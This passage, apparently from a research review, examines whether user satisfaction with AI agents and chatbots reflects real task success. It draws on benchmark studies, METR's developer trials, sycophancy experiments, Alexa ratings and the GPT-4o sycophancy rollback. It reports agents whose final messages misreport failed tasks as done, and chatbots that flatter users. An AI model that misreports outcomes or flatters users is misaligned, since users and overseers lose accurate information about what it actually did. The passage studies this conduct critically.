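A developer could not tell from the panel's satisfaction whether the task had failed. The 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points because it is based on only 40 satisfied transcripts. The rank correlation between satisfaction and success is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 transcripts. It was −0.147, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.01 if the transcripts were independent, so a positive link is unlikely in this sample. Random rating error can hide a link, but these raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

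Besides satisfaction, the panel rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. None of these four ratings had a correlation with success above 0.09. All five ratings were closely related to one another, so they probably reflect a single overall impression.

The raters' instructions may explain part of the result. Bodhwani and colleagues told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and reminded them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Raters who follow such instructions will try to ignore any evidence of failure they notice. They were also reading conversations in which language models played the customers, so they had not suffered the consequences of a failure themselves, such as losing a flight.

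#### The crippled agents

Bodhwani and colleagues limited how much the four crippled configurations could write or do. They conclude that success collapsed while satisfaction stayed nearly flat. The averages for the individual configurations are more interesting:

| Configuration | Success rate | Panel's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eight working configurations | 62% to 68% | 3.24 to 4.67 |
| Very short limit on each output | 20% | 2.94 |
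| Even shorter limit, and at most 12 steps | 2% | 3.12 |
| Shortest limit, and a stop at the first error | 0% | 2.69 |
| At most six steps | 0% | 4.64 |

The panel rated three of the four impaired agents below every working one. A limit on output can cut a message off in the middle, which a reader will notice. The fourth impaired agent, which was limited to six steps, received the second-highest rating of all 12 configurations. It wrote normal messages, but the conversation ended before it could do what the customer had asked. Each average comes from only about a dozen transcripts, so the exact order is unreliable, but the pattern is what one would expect if raters penalise visible failures.

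#### LLM judges and differences between settings

Two kinds of LLM judge also scored the transcripts of the 25 agents. A satisfaction-only judge read the messages a customer would see and rated how the conversation felt. A policy-aware judge also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, with instructions to prioritize company policy and solving the problem. Overall, 40.2% of these conversations failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations that the satisfaction-only judge rated as satisfying and 20.0% among those that the policy-aware judge accepted.

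Another way to compare the judges is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The policy-aware judge had an AUC of 0.73 and the satisfaction-only judge 0.49. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy-aware judge's access to the evidence. But the judges also had different instructions, and a judge asked about feelings might do no better even if it could see the tool calls.

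The gap between satisfaction and success varied widely by setting. Of the conversations that the satisfaction-only judge rated satisfactory, 24.1% failed in the shop and 62.1% failed at the airline. People rated a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, and 12 of the 31 sessions they gave at least 8 out of 10 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer. These figures alone don't show that satisfaction is more informative in a shop, because airline tasks may fail more often.

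There is some evidence that the satisfaction-only judge's approval was informative in the shop tasks. Bodhwani and colleagues reran the Sonnet configurations on these tasks with a different model playing the customer. Among conversations the judge approved, 52.9% failed with the original simulated customer and 69.8% with the new one. They note that both figures are far above 20%, which they consider the most a valid measure should allow. But 68% and 79% of all conversations failed, respectively, so the approved ones were a little less likely to fail.

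One explanation for the airline's figures is that the check measures whether the agent did what the company wants. If a customer demands a forbidden change to a basic economy ticket, the agent passes by refusing and fails by giving in, but the customer would probably be happier if it gave in. If a test contains many such tasks, satisfaction and measured success can differ even when no failures are hidden.

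#### Choosing between agents

The policy-aware judge ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the success check, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with 0.9% of pairs that were further apart. The success rates have standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so in some close pairs the agent with the lower measured rate may be the better one. Averaging four judges left the error rate for close pairs at 31%, since the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

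These figures come from a judge that had access to the tool calls, so they are not results about satisfaction. The satisfaction-only judge ranked agents better than its AUC would suggest. The published averages for the 25 agents give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between its ratings and success. It preferred the worse agent in about 10% of the pairs that were far apart and 30% of the close ones. Its ratings probably correlate with success because more capable models both write more pleasant messages and complete more tasks. A company choosing between a weak and a strong model could therefore get some use out of satisfaction ratings, even if it can't tell from them which customers' bookings failed. The ratings are much less useful for choosing between versions of one model, which is the choice many developers face.

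Satisfaction also depended on the type of customer. Anxious and haggling simulated customers had the same success rate, 38%, but the satisfaction-only judge's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of seven. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to correct the policy-aware judge's scores for customer type, using the human ratings. On the data used to fit the correction, the judge's rank correlation with success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. On a type of customer left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, slightly lower than without the correction. PARADISE's weights may also work less well for new groups of users.

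The strongest claim in GAUGE, a preprint, is that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success. This goes beyond the evidence. The claim holds for the panel's 150 transcripts, which included a larger share of failures than the 25 agents produced, but not for comparisons between very different models, and probably not for the shop tasks.

### PersonaCUABench

Unlike the studies above, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed the same rater a conversation before and after revealing what had happened, using simulated users as raters. It tested nine models as computer-use agents, which operate a web browser on a person's behalf. The test included 38 information tasks, such as comparing products, and 36 action tasks, such as sending a message or booking a stay on a copy of a real website.

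Each of the 44 simulated users had its own age, income, education and habits. It was given the original task but phrased the request the way a person with that profile might. When the agent finished, the simulated user saw its answer and the open browser tabs, rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether it believed the task was done. For tasks meant to change a website, it then saw what had changed and rated the agent again.

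After users saw the result, their average satisfaction with failed action tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.39, and the share of these tasks that they believed were done fell from 56% to 27%. Ratings of successful tasks fell much less. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.76, which means that success and failure could be distinguished considerably better from the ratings.

Part of this drop is misleading, because sometimes the user had asked the agent to stop. One user wanted to approve a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent prepared the offer and waited, as it should have, but the website's check counted this as a failure because no offer had gone out. Li and colleagues looked separately at 343 action runs that scored worse than the same model had with the original wording of the task:

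| Type of run | Runs | Rating before the check | Rating after the check | Believed done before | Believed done after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rightly stopped at the user's request | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failures | 205 | 3.25 | 2.42 | 46% | 27% |

Satisfaction fell most for the agents that had followed instructions. The simulated users still knew the original task, which required sending the offer, and seem to have judged the agents by it. For the other failures, satisfaction fell by 0.83 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of checking. Even after seeing the state of the website, users overlooked the evidence of failure in 27% of these failed tasks and believed they were done.

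False reports seem to have raised ratings too. Among the other failures, the average rating before the check was 3.47 when the agent's last message misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it was accurate. This comparison is observational, and the tasks on which agents misreport may differ in other ways. The failures with false reports still got higher ratings after the check.

The rate of misreporting also differed between models. On action tasks where a model lost points, 39% of the final messages from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were inconsistent with the outcome, compared with 6% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. If misreports raise ratings, ranking the models by satisfaction may put them in the wrong order.

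Success didn't guarantee satisfaction either. When agents fully completed a task for one of the 44 users, the user gave the top rating in 62.7% of cases and a rating of 3 or lower in 25.9%. When the user only passed on the original instruction, these figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. Agents could meet every original requirement and still ignore something the user had added.

Li and colleagues also had two people rate a selection of the same runs. Their agreement with the simulated users, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.37 and 0.44 before the check and 0.33 and 0.30 after it. Because this agreement is weak, the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

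### Does visibility explain the different results?

The studies roughly fit the idea that satisfaction follows success when raters can see the outcome:

| Study and rater | What the rater could see of the outcome | Link with success |
|---|---|---|
| Litman and Pan: callers | The train times and the system's misunderstandings | Weight of 0.33 in a formula that explains 55% of the variance |
| Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues: programmers | The assistant's answers and the code it cited | Not significant in 32 dialogues |
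| Bodhwani and colleagues: panel | The agent's messages | Rank correlation of −0.15 |
| Li and colleagues: simulated users, action tasks | The agent's answer and open tabs | AUC of 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues: same users after checking | Also what had changed on the website | AUC of 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues: simulated users, information tasks | The answer itself and open tabs | Correlation of 0.59 |

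The change among Li and colleagues' users is the best evidence for this explanation, since the user, agent and run stayed the same. The GAUGE panel's low ratings for agents whose messages were cut off, and its high rating for the agent that ran out of steps, also fit. So does the contrast between information tasks and action tasks, because an answer is most of what the user wanted, while a message about a booking only reports on it. However, the simulated users knew what a complete answer should contain, and real users often don't.

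Some raters missed failures even when they could see the evidence, because raters also need the knowledge to recognise a failure and a reason to look for it. In one of the maths sessions, the student had to find the total number of passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330. The chat contained everything needed to spot the mistake, but the student gave the session 10 out of 10. The programmer who accepted a file for resetting passwords could have noticed the problem from the file's name. In a shop conversation, an agent claimed to have changed all of a customer's T-shirt orders but had missed one. The policy-aware judge had the tool calls and still gave it 7 out of 7.

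Several other differences could explain why TOOT's users behaved differently from GAUGE's panel. TOOT's questionnaire asked about finding the right schedule, while GAUGE's raters were told to concentrate on how the service felt. Unlike GAUGE's panel, TOOT's users rated calls they had made themselves. The two kinds of system also fail in different ways. When TOOT misheard a caller, the call became unpleasant and a wrong result became more likely, so satisfaction and success would have fallen together even if the caller never learned that the train was wrong. A current chatbot can fail without such a warning. Of the 1,485 failures among GAUGE's 25 agents, 96.5% occurred in conversations that ended normally.

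This last explanation is hard to separate from visibility, since a system that mishears people also makes its failures easier to notice. The effect of asking different questions is easier to test. To test visibility first, researchers could have real customers make their own bookings with the same agent, show a randomly chosen half the reservation, and then ask everyone the same question about satisfaction. If visibility matters, ratings from the customers who saw the reservation should follow success more closely. Researchers could then measure how much the wording contributes by asking some customers in each half about their feelings and others about the result.

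## Randomised experiments with people: approval, self-assessment and measured results

The reservation is shown to a randomly chosen half of the customers because those who look it up on their own may differ from the rest. They might be more careful, for instance, or have more complicated bookings. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two halves, and these shrink as the groups grow. If the halves' ratings of the agent differ by more than chance would explain, the difference probably comes from seeing the reservation.

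If researchers randomly give people one of two chatbots, they learn how the choice of chatbot affects average satisfaction and average success. Any link between users' satisfaction and their success is still only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign satisfaction at random.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers can tell how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When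 AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they were free to work without AI.

The outcome was the relative change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Developers predicted before starting that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their later estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

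The measured times also came from the developers, who noted how long they spent on each task and usually recorded their screens. They were fairly good at judging individual tasks, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But neither they nor anyone else could observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, whereas the airline could show its customer the database. Researchers can estimate the difference between conditions only by averaging over many randomly assigned tasks.

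Developers may have thought AI made them faster because it made the work feel easier, although Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this unclear. In the recordings, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

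The trial was small, and developers knew which tasks allowed AI, so this knowledge could have affected how they worked or reported their time. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown would occur in other settings or with later tools.

#### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time for both returning developers and new recruits, but both intervals include no effect. The estimated reduction was 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% for new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

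METR considers these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A coin flip makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks people submit, so if developers hold back the tasks where AI would help most, the experiment underestimates its benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

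Since the follow-up, it is misleading to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools. METR thinks AI probably helps developers more in 2026 than it did in early 2025. Developers may still misjudge the benefit, however. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The returning developers' 18% reduction in task time corresponds to working about 1.2 times as fast.

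These figures come from different people doing different tasks, and the experiment probably missed some of the largest gains, so we can't use them to calculate how much the respondents exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey. METR knew of no study besides the 2025 trial that compared estimated and measured gains for the same people. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, and METR tentatively suspects that knowing about the earlier result made them more cautious.

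### Chatbots that take the user's side

A developer can check an estimated time saving against the measured time, but success is harder to define when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them excessively) with 2,405 people in the United States.

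In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to either approve or disapprove of what the user had done.

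The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with the approving version than with the disapproving one, with 95% intervals. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
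| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

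For the imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them more confident in a position that most people had rejected. If the forum's verdicts were right, the replies they preferred made their judgement worse.

The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody had established who was in the wrong. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. It may therefore have talked some people into apologies they didn't owe. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance changes how people judge their own conflicts, but it doesn't show that the approving version always left them with a worse judgement.

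The experiment also had no neutral version, so the ratings may differ because people liked approval, disliked criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The approving model was at least realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

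The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. They rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it (95% interval 0.30 to 0.99), but here too the higher rating came with no significant difference in how much the reply influenced them.

Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often with the disapproving one. A user who is told they did nothing wrong can't see that the same chatbot would also have told the other person that they did nothing wrong. Like the developers, the user lacks the evidence that would correct their impression, because the other person's conversation with the chatbot never took place.

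The experiments provide less evidence about conduct than about intentions. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised in real life. Participants also completed the questionnaires straight after a single exchange. A user might think much less of the chatbot if its advice ended a friendship a month later, but a short experiment can't capture this or show whether people who say they would use the chatbot again really do.

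### A chatbot that improved both measures

Satisfaction and quality can also rise together. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested chatbots that help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned 5,960 users of Google's health app to one of three versions, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control version had instructions to answer health questions and keep a summary. The other two led the patient through a fixed series of steps, including what to expect and which questions to ask. The results for these two were similar, so Tan and colleagues combined them.

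Patients rated their satisfaction after the chat, and three primary care doctors who didn't know about the study's design rated a sample of completed conversations. The intervals for the differences are calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes:

| Measure | Control | Structured versions | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients satisfied with the tool | 62.0% of 79 | 74.0% of 381 | 12 points (0 to 24) |
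| Conversations that doctors rated comprehensive at every step | 50.6% of 83 | 67.2% of 189 | 17 points (4 to 29) |

The doctors rated medical safety highly in over 90% of conversations with either type of chatbot and found no significant difference between the two. The structured versions seem to have been more thorough, and patients liked them better.

Only 1,656 of the users started a conversation, and Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, weren't about health or had begun in the wrong part of the app. This left 37% of the control group's conversations and 46% of the others. Because these exclusions depended on what happened after random assignment, the remaining groups may have differed from the start. For example, 35% of the conversations with the structured versions were about specialist appointments, compared with 23% in the control group. The difference in satisfaction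 remained significant after adjusting for the type of appointment, age, sex and other factors. All the researchers work for Google, which makes the chatbot.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' answers and doctors' ratings of the same conversations, and concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. However, they tested whether the correlation was stronger than 0.30, and a true correlation of 0.2 would not have passed this test even with a very large sample. The result therefore doesn't rule out a weak correlation or, because the sample was limited, a moderate one.

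The rise in both averages is consistent with individual ratings being unrelated. If satisfaction and comprehensiveness were completely unrelated within each group, the differences between the groups would still produce a correlation across all conversations, but with these percentages it would be only about 0.02. As in GAUGE, satisfaction ratings could then show which chatbot was better, but not which conversations were poor.

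The doctors also rated only the quality of the preparation, not what it achieved. Two weeks later, 59 respondents had seen a doctor. The visit had matched expectations for 78.3% of those who had used a structured version and 69.2% of the control group, but the control group had only 13 people, so the comparison provides very little evidence.

Better preparation may make patients less satisfied with the appointment. In the *Directional AI Advice* (2026) experiment, doctors found patients with access to a chatbot better prepared and clearer. But 83.3% of these patients were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others, and they reported significantly less smooth communication. One suggested explanation is that the chatbot raised expectations that the doctors didn't always meet. The difference in satisfaction is small and may be due to chance. These patients were also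 rating the doctor's visit, whereas Tan and colleagues asked about the chatbot, so neither measure can replace the other.

### Different users, different results

Accurate medical advice is useful only if people act on it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany without professional medical training to read a real patient's description of symptoms and decide whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and asked them to decide again.

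The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after, p = 0.79). Everyone received advice, so part of any change could come from thinking about the case twice. But both groups had a second chance, so this can't easily explain the difference between them.

Kopka and colleagues had expected ChatGPT to help because language models tested alone had scored slightly higher than laypeople. A systematic review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to ChatGPT's result in the trial but a better guide to Ada's. Ada had previously solved 19 of the 27 cases used in the trial (70%), so participants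 gained about two thirds of what they could have gained by always following it.

The researchers had pasted the full text into ChatGPT and participants saw only its answer, so poor descriptions of the symptoms can't explain its result. Either the advice was often wrong or unclear, or people didn't follow good advice. In separate interviews with 24 people who used the systems themselves, some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Some also trusted a system more when using it felt like a social interaction, which has little to do with whether its advice is right. The trial took participants about four minutes and didn't measure satisfaction. Real patients could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, but they could also leave out an important symptom, so their results might be better or worse.

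Language models have greatly helped users who have more training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 medical students access to a language model. Students with access named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others (adjusted odds ratio 7.0, 95% interval 3.8 to 14.4). In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with access and none of the others gave the correct diagnosis. Medical students may be better than laypeople at using a model's suggestions, but the cases and the question also differed. To isolate the effect of the user, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases and the same model.

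In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they were more familiar with. Becker and colleagues cite two other experiments in which developers did artificial programming tasks 56% and 21% faster with AI. They caution that comparisons between subgroups of their small trial are only suggestive. If familiarity does make the slowdown worse, a company that tests a coding assistant on new employees could conclude that it saves time, even though it slows down the people who know the code best.

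## Records from deployed chatbots: buttons, votes and continued use

A company that has released a chatbot can study real users with their own problems, without recruiting testers. It can record whether they click thumbs up or down, repeat a request or come back the next day. These records are far larger than the data from any of the experiments above. But users choose whether to leave a rating, and the company rarely learns whether their tasks succeeded.

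### What operators record and whom they miss

| Signal | Who provides it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to click | People may click mostly after very good or very bad answers |
| Rating at the end of a chat | Users who are still there when the question comes | Those who quit in annoyance are missing |
| Vote between two answers | Users who see both | They may be unable to check either answer |
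| Repeated or rephrased request | Everyone | The user may be building on a good answer |
| Leaving | Everyone | People leave when they are finished and when they give up |
| Coming back | Everyone | The first answer may have been wrong, or there may be no alternative |

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa sometimes asks users "Did I answer your question?" Park, Yuan and colleagues compared the replies with trained annotators' judgements in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*. Users said yes or no for 4,729 of 7,447 requests, and the annotators agreed with 97.4% of those replies. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79. If users and annotators approved at similar rates, these two figures imply that about 93% of the users' replies were favourable.

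The figure is so high partly because Alexa doesn't ask the question when people interrupt it or tell it to stop, which are both strong signs of dissatisfaction. Many other people hear the question and don't answer, but the annotators judged that Alexa had served most of them well. It would therefore be wrong to count silence as a complaint, or to assume that everyone who gave no answer was like those who did. The theory section covers how far such differences in response can move an average.

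The agreement with annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Park and colleagues point out, annotators don't fully know what a user wanted. If Alexa gives a plausible but wrong weather forecast, the user and the annotator may both approve of it.

Operators can't ask everyone for feedback, because frequent questions are annoying. Alexa asked about only 0.01% of eligible requests. To cover the rest, Park and colleagues trained one model to predict users' answers and another to predict annotators' judgements. Their system uses the user's real answer if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the first model's prediction if that model is confident enough, and the second model's if not. Both models use clues from the surrounding conversation, such as rephrasing and interruptions.

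Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues had already tried something similar with Cortana, Microsoft's former voice assistant. In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, 60 interns at an IT company carried out ten tasks each in a quiet room. Satisfying sessions were more likely to end with Cortana carrying out a command, while sessions that ended with an error message or an unanswered question from Cortana suggested dissatisfaction. For tasks such as making a call or setting an alarm, a model based only on such sequences of actions predicted whether users were satisfied, with an average F-measure of 0.79.

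In the same sessions, satisfaction correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with users' own ratings of whether they had reached their goal. This correlation is strong, but it may be inflated because the same person gave both ratings. The prediction model may also miss some failures, because a booking call that failed without warning would probably be logged as a command carried out. At best, a model that predicts satisfaction will reproduce the ratings users would have given, including mistaken ones.

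Park and colleagues also suggest measuring success with signals from the service that carries out the task. A ticket-booking service could count a booking as successful if it issued a confirmation and the user didn't cancel within, say, five minutes. This check would catch the false confirmation in the flight example only if the signal came from the airline's reservation system rather than from the agent's message.

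### The Alexa Prize

From 2017, Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots" for casual conversation. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year, when users started more than a million conversations. Alexa connected each user to a randomly chosen bot without naming it, and after the conversation asked them to rate from one to five stars how they felt about speaking with it again.

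Socialbots are meant to be enjoyable and have no set task to complete, so users' ratings of them should be about as valid as such ratings ever are. The ratings were still very noisy. Their standard deviation was 1.5 stars, compared with 1.4 if users had picked each of the five scores equally often.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the winner of the 2018 competition. Users gave 44% of them five stars and 11% one star. An expert read 50 of the five-star conversations and rated 27 of them lower. Since the expert could only disagree with a top score by lowering it, this result is weaker evidence against the users' ratings than it seems.

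A comparison of pairs is more informative. Two researchers read about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one after which they would be more likely to come back. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but disagreed with the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs:

| Difference between the two users' ratings | Share of pairs in which the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation |
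|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

A one-star difference therefore predicted which conversation the researchers would prefer little better than a coin toss. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) also found low agreement between users and an expert in 100 Alexa Prize conversations. This doesn't prove that the users were wrong, since they know better than anyone reading the transcript whether they enjoyed the conversation. But one user may give four stars where another who enjoyed the conversation just as much would give five.

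Such differences largely cancel out in an average. With a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average of 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.015. Because Alexa assigned the bots at random, no bot could score well just by attracting generous users. According to *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), an earlier analysis of 15 bots found a correlation of 0.93 between their average ratings from Alexa users and from Amazon employees. Amazon could therefore rank the bots with some confidence, but it couldn't rely on a single rating to tell whether a conversation had gone badly.

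The average ratings also depended on who answered and what they were asked. Users overall gave about 3 stars. People who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8, so returning to a bot did not indicate above-average satisfaction. More than 2,000 recruited users, who were asked how engaging the conversation was, gave 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people rate a bot more strictly when they examine it for one particular quality, although the recruits may also have differed from other users.

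Amazon treated long conversations as a sign of engagement, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no relationship between length and rating in data from the 2017 competition, while *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) describes the number of turns as a strong baseline that no other simple measure had beaten. The two results may come from different bots. In the studies of TOOT and GitHub Copilot, where users had a task, longer interactions went with lower satisfaction.

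A model trained to predict individual ratings did only moderately well. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.352 with the actual ratings. *Conversational AI* (2018) calls this correlation strong, but the predictions explain about 12% of the variance in the ranks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The university teams used the ratings to improve their socialbots, and the average rose from 2.76 to 3.16 stars before the finals. Higher ratings are close to the goal itself for a bot meant to be good company. People also use ChatGPT for advice and information, so OpenAI took a larger risk when it began training on user approval.

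OpenAI published an explanation of the episode within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats.

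The update then generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their behaviour with that of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It chose to go with the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and launched the update.

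The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had little reason to invent these events, since they concern its own conduct and make it look careless. Its explanation of the cause is much less certain. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believes that these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some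 cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal or say how much weight the signal had, so the episode doesn't prove that training on thumbs caused the sycophancy. It is better evidence of the limits of OpenAI's A/B tests. These were randomised experiments, and they may have correctly shown that users liked the new version. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side. But OpenAI's tests measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly checked the model against the same kind of approval it had been trained to win. The testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure, meaning one not used in training.

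In response, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. Its account was published too early to show whether these changes worked.

Averages also hide disagreement among users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately weak business ideas or pretending to be someone else, and had caught it flattering them. Others, often isolated or in distress, wanted the affirmation. A thumbs up from the second group may be sincere but give the operator no evidence of whether the advice was sound.

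### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Anthropic has examined what kinds of conversation its users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They distinguished three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
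- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

One language model first removed conversations where the question was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. For instance, when a user fears they have a rare disease, the potential for reality distortion is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share the symptoms, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, many of them could still be off by one level.

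Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

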